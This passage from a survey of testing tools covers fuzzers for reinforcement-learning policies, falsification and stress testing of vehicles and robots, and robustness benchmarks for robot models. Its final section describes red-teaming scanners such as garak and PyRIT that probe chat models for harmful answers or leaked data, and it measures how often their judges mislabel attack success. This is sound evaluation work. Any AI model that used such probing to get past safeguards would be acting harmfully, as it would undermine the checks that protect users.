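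MDPFuzz recognises unfamiliar sequences by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, to the states of earlier episodes. A sequence that is improbable under the model counts as new. This analysis can be very slow. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) needed about 553 seconds to analyse one test on Humanoid, a simulated robot whose starting state is described by 47 numbers. They switched off this part of MDPFuzz because preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days.

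CureFuzz, from He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, has a cheaper measure of novelty. It uses two small neural networks. The target network $T$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $P$ learns to reproduce $T$'s output on every state the fuzzer visits. The novelty of an episode with states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the average prediction error:

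$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert T(s_i) - P(s_i) \rVert^2.$$

$T$ produces similar outputs for similar states, although the outputs themselves have no meaning. The predictor therefore matches them well near states it was trained on and poorly elsewhere. CureFuzz picks seeds by combining the prediction error with an estimate of how likely each seed is to cause a crash.

SeqDivFuzz saves time by abandoning episodes that look too similar to earlier ones. While an episode is running, a neural network compares its states with those of previous episodes.

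Quality-diversity search replaces the pool with a grid in which each cell represents one kind of behaviour. For a walking robot, the two axes might be its average speed and how far it leans. Each cell keeps only the start with the lowest return. A start that leads to an unusual stumble can therefore stay in the grid, even if the search has found others that lead to worse falls of a more common kind.

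### Gimitest

Most simulators offer no direct way to choose an arbitrary starting state, so a tester would normally have to modify each one. Gimitest, the policy tester that Gross and colleagues described in July 2026, avoids this by wrapping the simulator's step and reset functions instead of changing its source code.

At every step, Gimitest runs the tester's changes and checks both before and after the original step function. For example, a tester can give a spacecraft an unexpected push at the start by writing a function that runs just after the reset. A logger, attached in the same way, stores the states, actions and rewards for later analysis.

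Gross and colleagues demonstrated Gimitest on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. They kept the landscape fixed and varied only the initial force on the craft. Gimitest ran three searches: random testing, an evolutionary search that keeps the initial forces with the lowest returns, and MDPFuzz without its check for unfamiliar sequences. The policy landed safely from most starts. The evolutionary search and MDPFuzz found failures in particular clusters, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the craft down and to the right. A tester who used only one of the guided searches might have concluded that the policy failed only in the clusters that search found.

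Gimitest was also tested on Cart Pole, where the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The test used the metamorphic relation that a policy able to balance the pole from a difficult start should also balance it when it starts closer to vertical. Gimitest found more than 100 cases where the policy did not. The relation assumes that a smaller tilt is easier, which may not hold if the pole is already swinging.

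Gimitest can't run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues have not yet studied environments that depend on a separate simulator, such as CARLA. Their demonstrations all use small games and physics tasks, so it is unclear how much work it would take to connect Gimitest to a realistic driving simulator.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Developers of fuzzers have usually tested them on different tasks, often without random testing as a baseline. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared five published methods with random testing on three tasks. Besides BipedalWalker and CARLA, they used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each method ran five times per task, for 12 hours each time. The researchers chose policies that seldom fail, with failure rates of 1.1% on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA in 1,000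 random tests.

The table gives the average number of distinct crashes per run, followed by the share of tests that produced one. G-Model uses a diffusion model to generate new starts instead of mutating old ones, and QDFuzz is a quality-diversity search.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
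| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but its advantage is clear only on BipedalWalker. On CARLA, its count varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average. The 95% interval for that average runs from about 90 to 490, which includes random testing's 157. On MountainCar, MDPFuzz and random testing differ by only 2%. Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because a 2024 replication study had found that simpler rules often work better than the original version's search for unfamiliar sequences.

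Random testing beat four of the five published methods on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and two of the five on CARLA. The more elaborate fuzzers did poorly partly because of how they manage their seeds. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively, and they ran out within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in each of the five runs, and the test began with 1,000 seeds. It most likely retires a seed after one crash, in which case the number of seeds limited the crash count, and the count doesn't show how well CureFuzz searches.

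The word "crash" here includes failing to reach a goal in time. On MountainCar, it means that the car has not reached the top of the hill within 200 steps. On CARLA, it covers both collisions and drives that don't reach their destination within 200 steps, so a very cautious driver can be counted as crashing without hitting anything.

### What a test costs

In 12 hours, random testing ran about 627,000 tests on MountainCar and 2,377 on CARLA. Each test took roughly 0.07 seconds on MountainCar and 18 seconds on CARLA, about 260 times as long.

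This difference largely determines whether a clever search is worthwhile. If a test takes $t$ seconds to run, the search adds $g$ seconds of its own, and a share $p$ of tests reveal a new crash, then the number of crashes found in time $B$ is

$$\frac{B\,p}{t+g}.$$

On MountainCar, MDPFuzz took about 0.097 seconds per test, of which its search added almost 0.03 seconds. It therefore ran 29% fewer tests than random testing in the same time, but each test was 44% more likely to reveal a crash, so it found about as many crashes overall. On CARLA, an extra 0.03 seconds on top of 18 would be negligible, so even a small improvement in $p$ would let MDPFuzz find more crashes than random testing in the same time. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests were three times as likely as random ones to reveal a crash, but it ran so few that it found fewer crashes overall.

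The time each test takes also limits what a tester can claim about a policy that passes. To conclude with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 random tests with no failures. That takes about three and a half minutes on MountainCar and 15 hours on CARLA. Running several simulators at once would shorten the wait, so Gimitest's lack of parallel runs is a more serious limitation for driving than for small games.

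Tests from a fuzzer can't replace those random tests, because a fuzzer deliberately searches for failures. Random testing's 6.61% on CARLA is a better estimate of how often the agent crashes than MDPFuzz's 15.19%, but only for the mixture of routes, weather and traffic that the random generator produces.

### Many crashes, few kinds of failure

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting conditions or the path differs. Since the starting conditions are continuous numbers, almost any two crashes count as distinct, so 11,945 distinct crashes could come from a few weaknesses. Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar crashes into clusters, once by starting conditions and once by what the policy did.

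On CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into two clusters of behaviour, the fewest of any method. The average was 10.4 clusters for G-Model, 8.4 for SeqDivFuzz and 6.2 for random testing. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many crashes as MDPFuzz, but they were much more varied. The order was different on BipedalWalker, where QDFuzz reached 16.4 clusters, random testing 15.8 and MDPFuzz 13, while the other three methods had two each.

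Varied starting conditions didn't guarantee varied failures either. SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker fell into eight clusters by starting condition but only two by behaviour. (The paper's discussion describes the eight as clusters of behaviour, but its table contradicts this.) Some of these averages are unreliable. For example, the standard deviation of CureFuzz's behaviour score on CARLA was 71% of the average.

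The variety of crashes may matter when developers use them to repair a policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes and then ran all six methods again. Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, the smallest collection, made the policy more robust against every method, with improvements ranging from 2% to 79.5%. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes cut the number QDFuzz found by 41.5%, but MDPFuzz then found 31% more than before, so checking the repair with QDFuzz alone would have made it look successful.

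This is a reason for caution about the repair results in the original papers. Pang and colleagues reported eliminating 79% of crashes, and the CureFuzz paper reports a 73% drop in faults when the same fuzzer tested the repaired policies. Neither figure measures how well the repaired policies would hold up against a different search.

### Bad policies and impossible tasks

A fuzzer can always make a policy fail by giving it an impossible task, such as stopping a car that starts a metre from a wall at full speed. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a fault only if an optimal policy could have avoided it from the same start. This is the right definition, but testers rarely have an optimal policy for comparison.

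Kang and colleagues instead counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same task, which proves that the task was possible. This is a form of differential testing, so it misses faults that the two policies share. The second policy for CARLA failed 2.5% of random tests, so the comparison probably also excludes some difficult but possible drives, and the crash counts are therefore conservative.

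Using more policies makes the check less dependent on any one of them. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, run every candidate test on $m$ policies and score its difficulty as

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail } x}{m} & \text{if at least one policy passes,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all of them fail.} \end{cases}$$

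If 12 of 15 policies fail a test, it scores 0.8, but if all 15 fail, it scores zero because it may be impossible to pass. The method then sorts the tests into a grid by the policies' behaviour and keeps the hardest test in each cell. The aim is a test suite that developers can reuse on new policies, whereas a fuzzer normally has to start again for each one.

On four simplified Atari games, Betten and colleagues could confirm that a generated failure was avoidable in only about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the game. They suspect that many of the other failures were impossible to avoid. A test counted as a failure if the game ended within ten steps, so some tests may have started from positions that were already lost. A fuzzer that doesn't check whether failures are avoidable could therefore report a large share that are not the policy's fault.

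They then tried the selected tests on 20 policies that had not been used to select them. When the candidate tests came from MDPFuzz, these policies failed tests selected with 15 policies about 5 to 17 percentage points more often than tests selected with one. Selecting with more policies made the tests harder, but with diminishing returns, while the amount of simulation needed rose in proportion to the number of policies.

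### Starting with the hardest cases

Reward-guided fuzzers also have trouble testing good policies. On Cart Pole, every successful episode earns a return of 500, so the return can't be used to tell which successes were close to failure. Lin, Meng and Zheng propose using knowledge of the task instead, since a tester usually knows roughly what makes a task hard, such as a fast-moving pole or a strong push on a spacecraft. Their method tests the hardest values first and then spreads further tests as evenly as possible.

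To spread tests across a one-dimensional range, the method picks the value farthest from its nearest tested neighbour. Suppose a starting value can lie between 0 and 1, and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap between tests is 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The boundary at 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the method tries 1 next. It therefore favours extreme values by default. On MountainCar, where the hardest start is near the bottom of the valley, the researchers remap the range so that the method tries the middle first.

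They tested policies that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests, and measured how many tests each method needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Hardest cases first | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 |
| MountainCar | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

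MDPFuzz did much better than the other methods on MountainCar, where returns fall gradually towards the region of failures and the human guess about the hardest starting state was slightly wrong. On Cart Pole, where the return doesn't help guide the search, both fuzzers did much worse than random testing. The new method's advantage over CureFuzz on Humanoid could be due to chance.

The comparison is a little unfair to the fuzzers. Lin, Meng and Zheng started each one with 2,000 randomly generated tests that the policy had passed. At Cart Pole's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would normally include four or five failures, so a real tester would probably have found one before the fuzzer began. The advantage over plain random testing is more convincing, because random testing needs no preparation.

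Testing only the hardest cases would still be a mistake, because Gimitest found Cart Pole failures on tasks that should have been easier than ones the policy had already solved. The even spread therefore matters as well as the initial guess.

### Letting a policy's own records supply the oracle

All these methods look for outright failures. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, look for episodes in which a policy succeeds but could have done better. Their tool, Delta, first runs CureFuzz on the policy and records every episode. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, entirely on those records. Finally, it runs both from the same starts and reports an issue whenever

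$$G_{\text{challenger}} > G_{\text{tested}} + \delta,$$

where $G$ is the return and $\delta$ is a margin that the tester chooses. This is differential testing again, but the tester doesn't need a second policy trained from scratch. It also avoids the problem of impossible tasks, since the challenger has just shown that a better result was possible.

In two-hour searches, Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per task across five small control and robot tasks. These issues are not crashes, and many may be trivial because He, Shi and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero. On MountainCar, where the policy loses one point per step, reaching the hilltop one step sooner was enough to count as an issue. The researchers divided the starting states into small regions, and the 3,752 issues on that task came from only about 58 of them.

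The issues were still useful for repair. After retraining on the challenger's better episodes, the policies no longer failed from 74% to 100% of the starts that had previously caused safety failures. A new CureFuzz search still found failures on four of the five tasks. On Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum, it found 265, down from 1,184 before the repair. As with the other repairs, the same fuzzer found the original failures and tested the repaired policies.

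## Simulators and search tools for whole vehicles and robots

Control engineers have their own tools for finding situations in which a system fails, but lists of machine-learning security tools seldom include them. This is partly because many of the control tools run in Matlab and test models built in Simulink, its companion program for simulating physical systems, while the 28-tool catalogue covers only Python projects.

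### Turning a requirement into a number

Policy fuzzers often use the return to guide their search, and the return depends on how the rewards were designed. Falsification instead starts from a requirement that the engineer writes in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For each simulated run, the tool computes a number that is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. Engineers call this number robustness, but it describes the safety margin of a single run, not a model's general resistance to disturbances.

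Take the requirement that a car always stays more than 2 metres from the car ahead. If $d_t$ is the distance at time $t$, the robustness is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 2).$$

If a run gives distances of 9, 6, 3.5, 2.4 and 4 metres, subtracting 2 leaves 7, 4, 1.5, 0.4 and 2. The smallest of these is $\rho$, so $\rho$ is 0.4 and the car passed by 40 cm. The tool then makes the lead car brake a little harder, and the distances become 9, 5.5, 2.8, 1.7 and 3. This lowers $\rho$ to −0.3, so the tool has found a counterexample. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a value of exactly zero as inconclusive. At a distance of exactly 2 metres, the car violates "more than 2 metres" but satisfies "at least 2 metres", and $\rho$ is zero for both.

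"Always" takes the smallest value over time because one bad moment violates the requirement. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. An optimiser then searches for inputs that minimise $\rho$.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the search with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so the optimiser searches over ten numbers. Full throttle for only the first three settings gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and $\rho$ is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which violates the requirement. A pass-or-fail oracle would record the first attempt only as a pass, but $\rho$ also gives the optimiser its distance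 from a violation.

The search can miss progress toward a failure when a requirement combines quantities in different units. If a requirement limits both road speed and engine speed, a run might have margins of 5 km/h and 400 revolutions per minute. "And" takes the smaller number, 5, so $\rho$ stays the same even if the next run cuts only the engine-speed margin, to 50.

### The falsification tools in 2026

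The two established toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), are now used largely as a basis for newer tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's falsification competition, which had eight entrants. Two of them, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, build on S-TaLiRo, and a third, Ψ-TaLiRo, is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. ForeSee builds on Breach, and FlexiFal uses Breach to compute robustness. ForeSee also avoids the problem with units by not comparing margins from different parts of a requirement.

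The benchmark has seven physical systems, including a fighter aircraft and a pacemaker. Neural networks control only two of them, a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. The tools only need to run a system, so most can treat a learned controller like any other.

One requirement closely resembles the 2-metre example. Five simulated cars drive in a line, and each of the four gaps must stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers' averages leave out failed attempts, so the last column below includes them.

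| Search method | Attempts that found a violation, of 10 | Average simulations in those attempts | Simulations per violation, with failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7 | 338 | 981 |
| ARIsTEO | 6 | 446 | 1,446 |
| ATheNA | 10 | 269 | 269 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 | 232 | 232 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 102 | 102 |

ARIsTEO did worse than random testing here, but its developers designed it for models that take hours to simulate. It searches on a fast approximation and checks only the promising inputs on the real model. ATheNA's search used hints that its developers wrote after studying each model. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, partly because the tools differ so much.

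Language models have recently become strong competitors. Random testing never broke the 120 speed limit in ten attempts, while GLLMPro, which asks GPT-5 for inputs, broke it on the first simulation every time. The signal names "throttle" and "speed" make the answer easy to guess. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own tool needed fewer simulations than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements, and typically succeeded on the first try for six. These benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data. A private system with uninformative signal names would be a harder test.

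A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists. No reported attempt found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement, for example. Part-X, an algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to quantify such results by estimating the share of all possible inputs that would cause a violation. For the condenser with a fixed input format, its upper bound was 0.0027% at 95% confidence. But these bounds are not yet safe to rely on. For the five cars, Part-X reported an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in nearly every attempt, and random testing found one about every 1,000 to 1,400 simulations.

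Verification tools can prove that no violation exists in a mathematical model of the system. They compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach, then check that it doesn't overlap the unsafe states. In the earlier lane-keeping model, $d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + e_t$, if the car is within 20 cm of the lane centre and no error exceeds 2 cm, its next position is at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 cm away, so it never goes further, whatever the sequence of errors. Real systems are much harder to verify, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that for many practical systems the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers six tools, including CORA and JuliaReach, on seven problems with nonlinear dynamics, and a related category in 2025 had five tools for loops with neural-network controllers. A proof doesn't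 cover behaviour that the model leaves out, such as skidding.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier accepts any violation within the permitted inputs, however improbable, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E,$$

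where $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions. The actions $a$ are the tester's, for instance errors added to a sensor, and the vehicle under test is part of the environment. The simulator has to report how probable each step was.

Suppose a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, and two sequences of four errors both cause a crash. The first has one error of 4 standard deviations and three of zero, and the second has four errors of 1.5 standard deviations. The probability density of a sequence is proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\sum x^2}$, where $x$ is each error in standard deviations, so the second is about 33 times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would report the second, and an engineer should probably worry about it more.

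*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used reinforcement learning to search for likely mid-air near-collisions in tests of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than Monte Carlo tree search, an older planning method, and was more efficient.

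The method shares some problems with policy fuzzers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that it tends to find accidents the vehicle could not have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues found more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

### Fault injection in a whole vehicle

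*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injects faults into a complete driving loop, using the CARLA simulator and a driving network trained by imitation. Data faults alter what the car measures, such as camera images, GPS positions or speed. Hardware faults flip bits or hold them at a fixed value, for example in a steering command on its way to the wheels. Timing faults delay, drop or reorder messages, and machine-learning faults add noise to the network's weights.

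AVFI's metrics describe driving rather than individual outputs. They include the share of trips completed in time and the number of traffic violations per kilometre, such as leaving the lane or driving on the kerb. Accidents are counted separately. Another metric, time to violation, is the delay between a fault and the first violation it causes, which is the time available to detect the fault and recover. Classifier tests don't need this metric because a wrong label is already an error when the classifier outputs it.

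Violations per kilometre rose significantly when AVFI delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds. At 36 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in that time. An open-loop test would have missed the problem because the network's output was correct for the image it had received.

Random faults rarely hurt a full driving system. For *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues made about 5,000 random injections into Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo over several weeks, and no car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. Some bit flips made DriveAV misclassify objects, but this never changed the driving commands. These systems combine several sensors, track objects over time, smooth their commands and recompute everything many times a second. The agent in Florence lacked most of this protection, and its faults recurred at every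 step.

The researchers' tool, DriveFI, looks for moments when a single fault would be dangerous. It defines the safety margin as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if $\delta$ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one motorway example, another car cut in and reduced $\delta$ from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time.

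With 41 fault types and 2,400 frames per drive, simulating all 98,400 possible faults at nine minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI instead records one fault-free drive and uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables influence one another, to predict the car's speed and heading just after each fault. It then calculates the stopping distance and simulates only the faults it predicts to be critical.

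On three drives with Apollo, the method picked 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards in simulation. These 460 were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. On one drive, where no other vehicle was in the car's path, it found no critical faults.

Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, but they compare 615 days for one drive with four hours for three, and leave out the 54 hours it took to simulate the chosen faults. Correcting both gives a factor of about 760, without counting the time for the random injections that supplied the training data. None of the 5,000 random injections caused a hazard, but at least 2,400 of them were bit flips in Nvidia's system, so they aren't directly comparable with the targeted search. If all 5,000 had come from the same list of faults on the same three drives, about eight should have caused hazards. The targeted search is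 still far better, but the zero result understates how well random injection works.

### Injecting false perceptions

Many different faults can cause the same perception error. For example, a dirty lens, a failed detector and an attack can all make a car miss a pedestrian. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore injects the errors directly, as changes to the list of objects that the perception software passes to the controller, and calls these changes hallucinations.

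The simulated car has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars have right of way. Its controller predicts gaps in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach one. The researchers ran 8,695 drives without hallucinations and 9,661 with them, covering 200 combinations of hallucination type, setting, probability and persistence. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with hallucinations. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so the share of drives with a collision rose from about 1% to 3% or 4%.

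| Hallucination | What the controller receives | Odds of a collision, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real car is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | No cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Cars rotated to one side by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Positions about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

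The size of an error is again a poor predictor of the harm. Rotating the other cars 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third car in the line cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of this junction.

They also report that hallucinations reduced the average minimum distance between cars from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, but part of this fall must be due to some other difference between the baseline drives and the rest. In the "permanent" setting, the software decided once, at the start of each drive, whether to inject a hallucination. The probabilities ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18.2%, so more than four-fifths of these drives should have had none. Even if every affected drive had a minimum distance of zero,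 the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres, less than the reported 1.60. The collision figures don't have this problem, since the odds of a collision at injection probabilities of 1% and 5% were not significantly different from the baseline.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a book into a desk caddy. The models now score very well under standard conditions, and several newer benchmarks change those conditions.

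*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) disturbs the whole loop, including images, instructions, the robot's actions and the physics of the objects. The seven models it tests kept only about 50% to 65% of their original success rates. CogACT fell from 94% to 58.3% and AVA-VLA from 95% to 49.7%, so AVA-VLA was clearly less robust despite its slightly better ordinary score. Some disturbances were relatively mild, and the models kept on average 78% of their success with a distracting extra object on the table and 70% when some of their actions were dropped. Other disturbances affected the models very unevenly, so one model can collapse without the average showing it.

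LIBERO-Plus, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, raises the difficulty in levels. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its own model did worst on LIBERO-Plus under changed lighting (53.5% success) and with unfamiliar backgrounds (55.6%). In the failures the paper illustrates, the robot kept moving until it ran out of time.

Resistance to disturbance can be a sign that a model doesn't use its input. *Colosseum V2* (2026) measured how models respond to altered instructions. On two-armed tasks, the success rate of the model π0.5 fell by 64% of its original value when the instruction was paraphrased, and by 91% when random words replaced it. Another model, ACT, barely changed in either case, probably because it doesn't use the instruction. π0.5's failure with random words is reasonable, since they don't specify a task, but its failure with paraphrases is a weakness.

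Success rates also don't measure how a robot completes a task. A robot that knocks over a glass while reaching for a book may still count as successful. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring both whether a robot succeeds and how disturbances change its behaviour.

### Unreliable verdicts, expensive runs and the real world

All these tools depend on the simulator, and in some simulators the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Software engineers call such tests flaky. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of their CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded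 them.

Fixing the random seed doesn't always make simulation runs repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as causes of the variation. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles appeared, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes, so two runs with the same settings may contain different traffic.

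Repeating tests is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. The CARLA scenarios in that 2025 study took about 13 minutes each on average, far longer than the short drives in the comparison of policy fuzzers, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. If a car fails a scenario in one run out of five, a tester needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of seeing a failure, which takes almost two and a half hours at 13 minutes per run.

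Flakiness is a particular problem for search tools, which keep the worst result they find and so may select runs that went badly by chance. Sorokin and colleagues suggest running each test in two simulators during the search and trusting the results on which the simulators agree. This should remove many false alarms, but it requires more computation and could discard a real failure that only one simulator models properly. For fault injection, a tester also needs to know how much the results vary without a fault, so Jha and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times without faults.

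Replaying a counterexample on an independent setup is a check that takes less effort. The falsification competition does this, which exposed some odd errors. One tool did not check behavior between its sampling points, so some of the violations it reported were not confirmed on closer inspection. In another case, a valid throttle angle just below 61.2° became invalid because the file format rounded it up to the limit.

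A reliable simulator can still misrepresent the real world. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones behave differently in simulated tests and in the corresponding real flights. Results for robot arms are more encouraging. *Colosseum V2* compared simulation with hardware on five tasks and found that it captured the overall trends across disturbances but didn't predict exact success rates. That supports using simulation to find a model's main weaknesses, but not to certify a failure rate.

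Physical tests have a similar problem. European safety tests use standardised dummies of cars, cyclists and pedestrians on moving platforms, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that testers must show that these dummies represent real traffic. Otherwise, a manufacturer could tune a car to brake for the dummy but not for a pedestrian in different clothes. Newer European rules for automated driving set requirements over a range of conditions instead of a few fixed tests, and let regulators retest production vehicles. This makes it harder to tune a car to the test, but somebody has to design, run and justify more scenarios.

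## Tools for language models and for agents that act through software

The newest family of testing tools is for language models, which take text and return text. Only three of the 28 tools in the GitHub catalogue test large language models. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) already described 16 "scanners", programs that automatically probe a chat model for weaknesses such as harmful answers or leaked data, so the catalogue probably undercounts these tools too.

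### How a scanner reaches its verdict

The open-source scanner garak, associated with Nvidia, is modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets to the computers on a network and analyses what comes back. *garak* (2024) describes "probes" that send prompts to the model and "detectors" that analyse the replies. The scanner has the same four parts as an image-attack library: an adapter (called a generator), test inputs (supplied by the probes), a test oracle (the detectors) and a metric (an attack success rate). *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) reports that garak had 33 categories of probes by late 2025.

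Most of garak's prompts are fixed in advance, and most of its detectors search the reply for particular words or patterns. Microsoft's PyRIT relies more on language models. One model writes the test prompts and another scores the replies, either as pass/fail or on a scale. PyRIT can also hold a conversation with the model under test, and the score after each reply determines whether the conversation continues.

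Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the metric as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and the evaluator $E$ returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model could word its reply in countless ways, but $E$ reduces each one to a label from a set of two. Even in a PyRIT conversation, where the model's replies affect the prompts it receives next, the result is a label on the whole conversation. Scanners have thus turned text generation back into a classification problem. The difference is that somebody labelled the stop sign before the test began, whereas software labels the reply afterwards and can get it wrong.

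### How often the judges are wrong

Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of four scanners. In the 2024 versions they tested, Garak's detectors had an error rate of up to 37% in recognising successful attacks, while PyRIT's model judges were the most reliable.

Erez and colleagues tested a newer version of garak on three models. They gave about 23,000 replies to both garak's own detectors and a language model acting as judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories. A second, independent model checked the replies in the 22 categories. Measured against its labels, garak's detectors were right 72% of the time and the first judge 89%. The second model could be biased towards another language model, although its labels matched a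 human's on 93% of 200 replies.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. In the category that tests whether a model goes along with false claims, garak's detector was right on 2% of replies. That is so much worse than guessing that the detector must be looking for the wrong thing, and reversing its verdicts would make it almost perfect. But garak's simple rules did better than the judge at recognising text repeated from training data, 88% against 79%, presumably because there is an exact string to search for. Replacing only the worst few detectors raised overall accuracy to 81.9% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15.

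Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the evaluator. That figure is closer to a worst case than a typical error, because they calculate the range as if all of an evaluator's mistakes went in the same direction.

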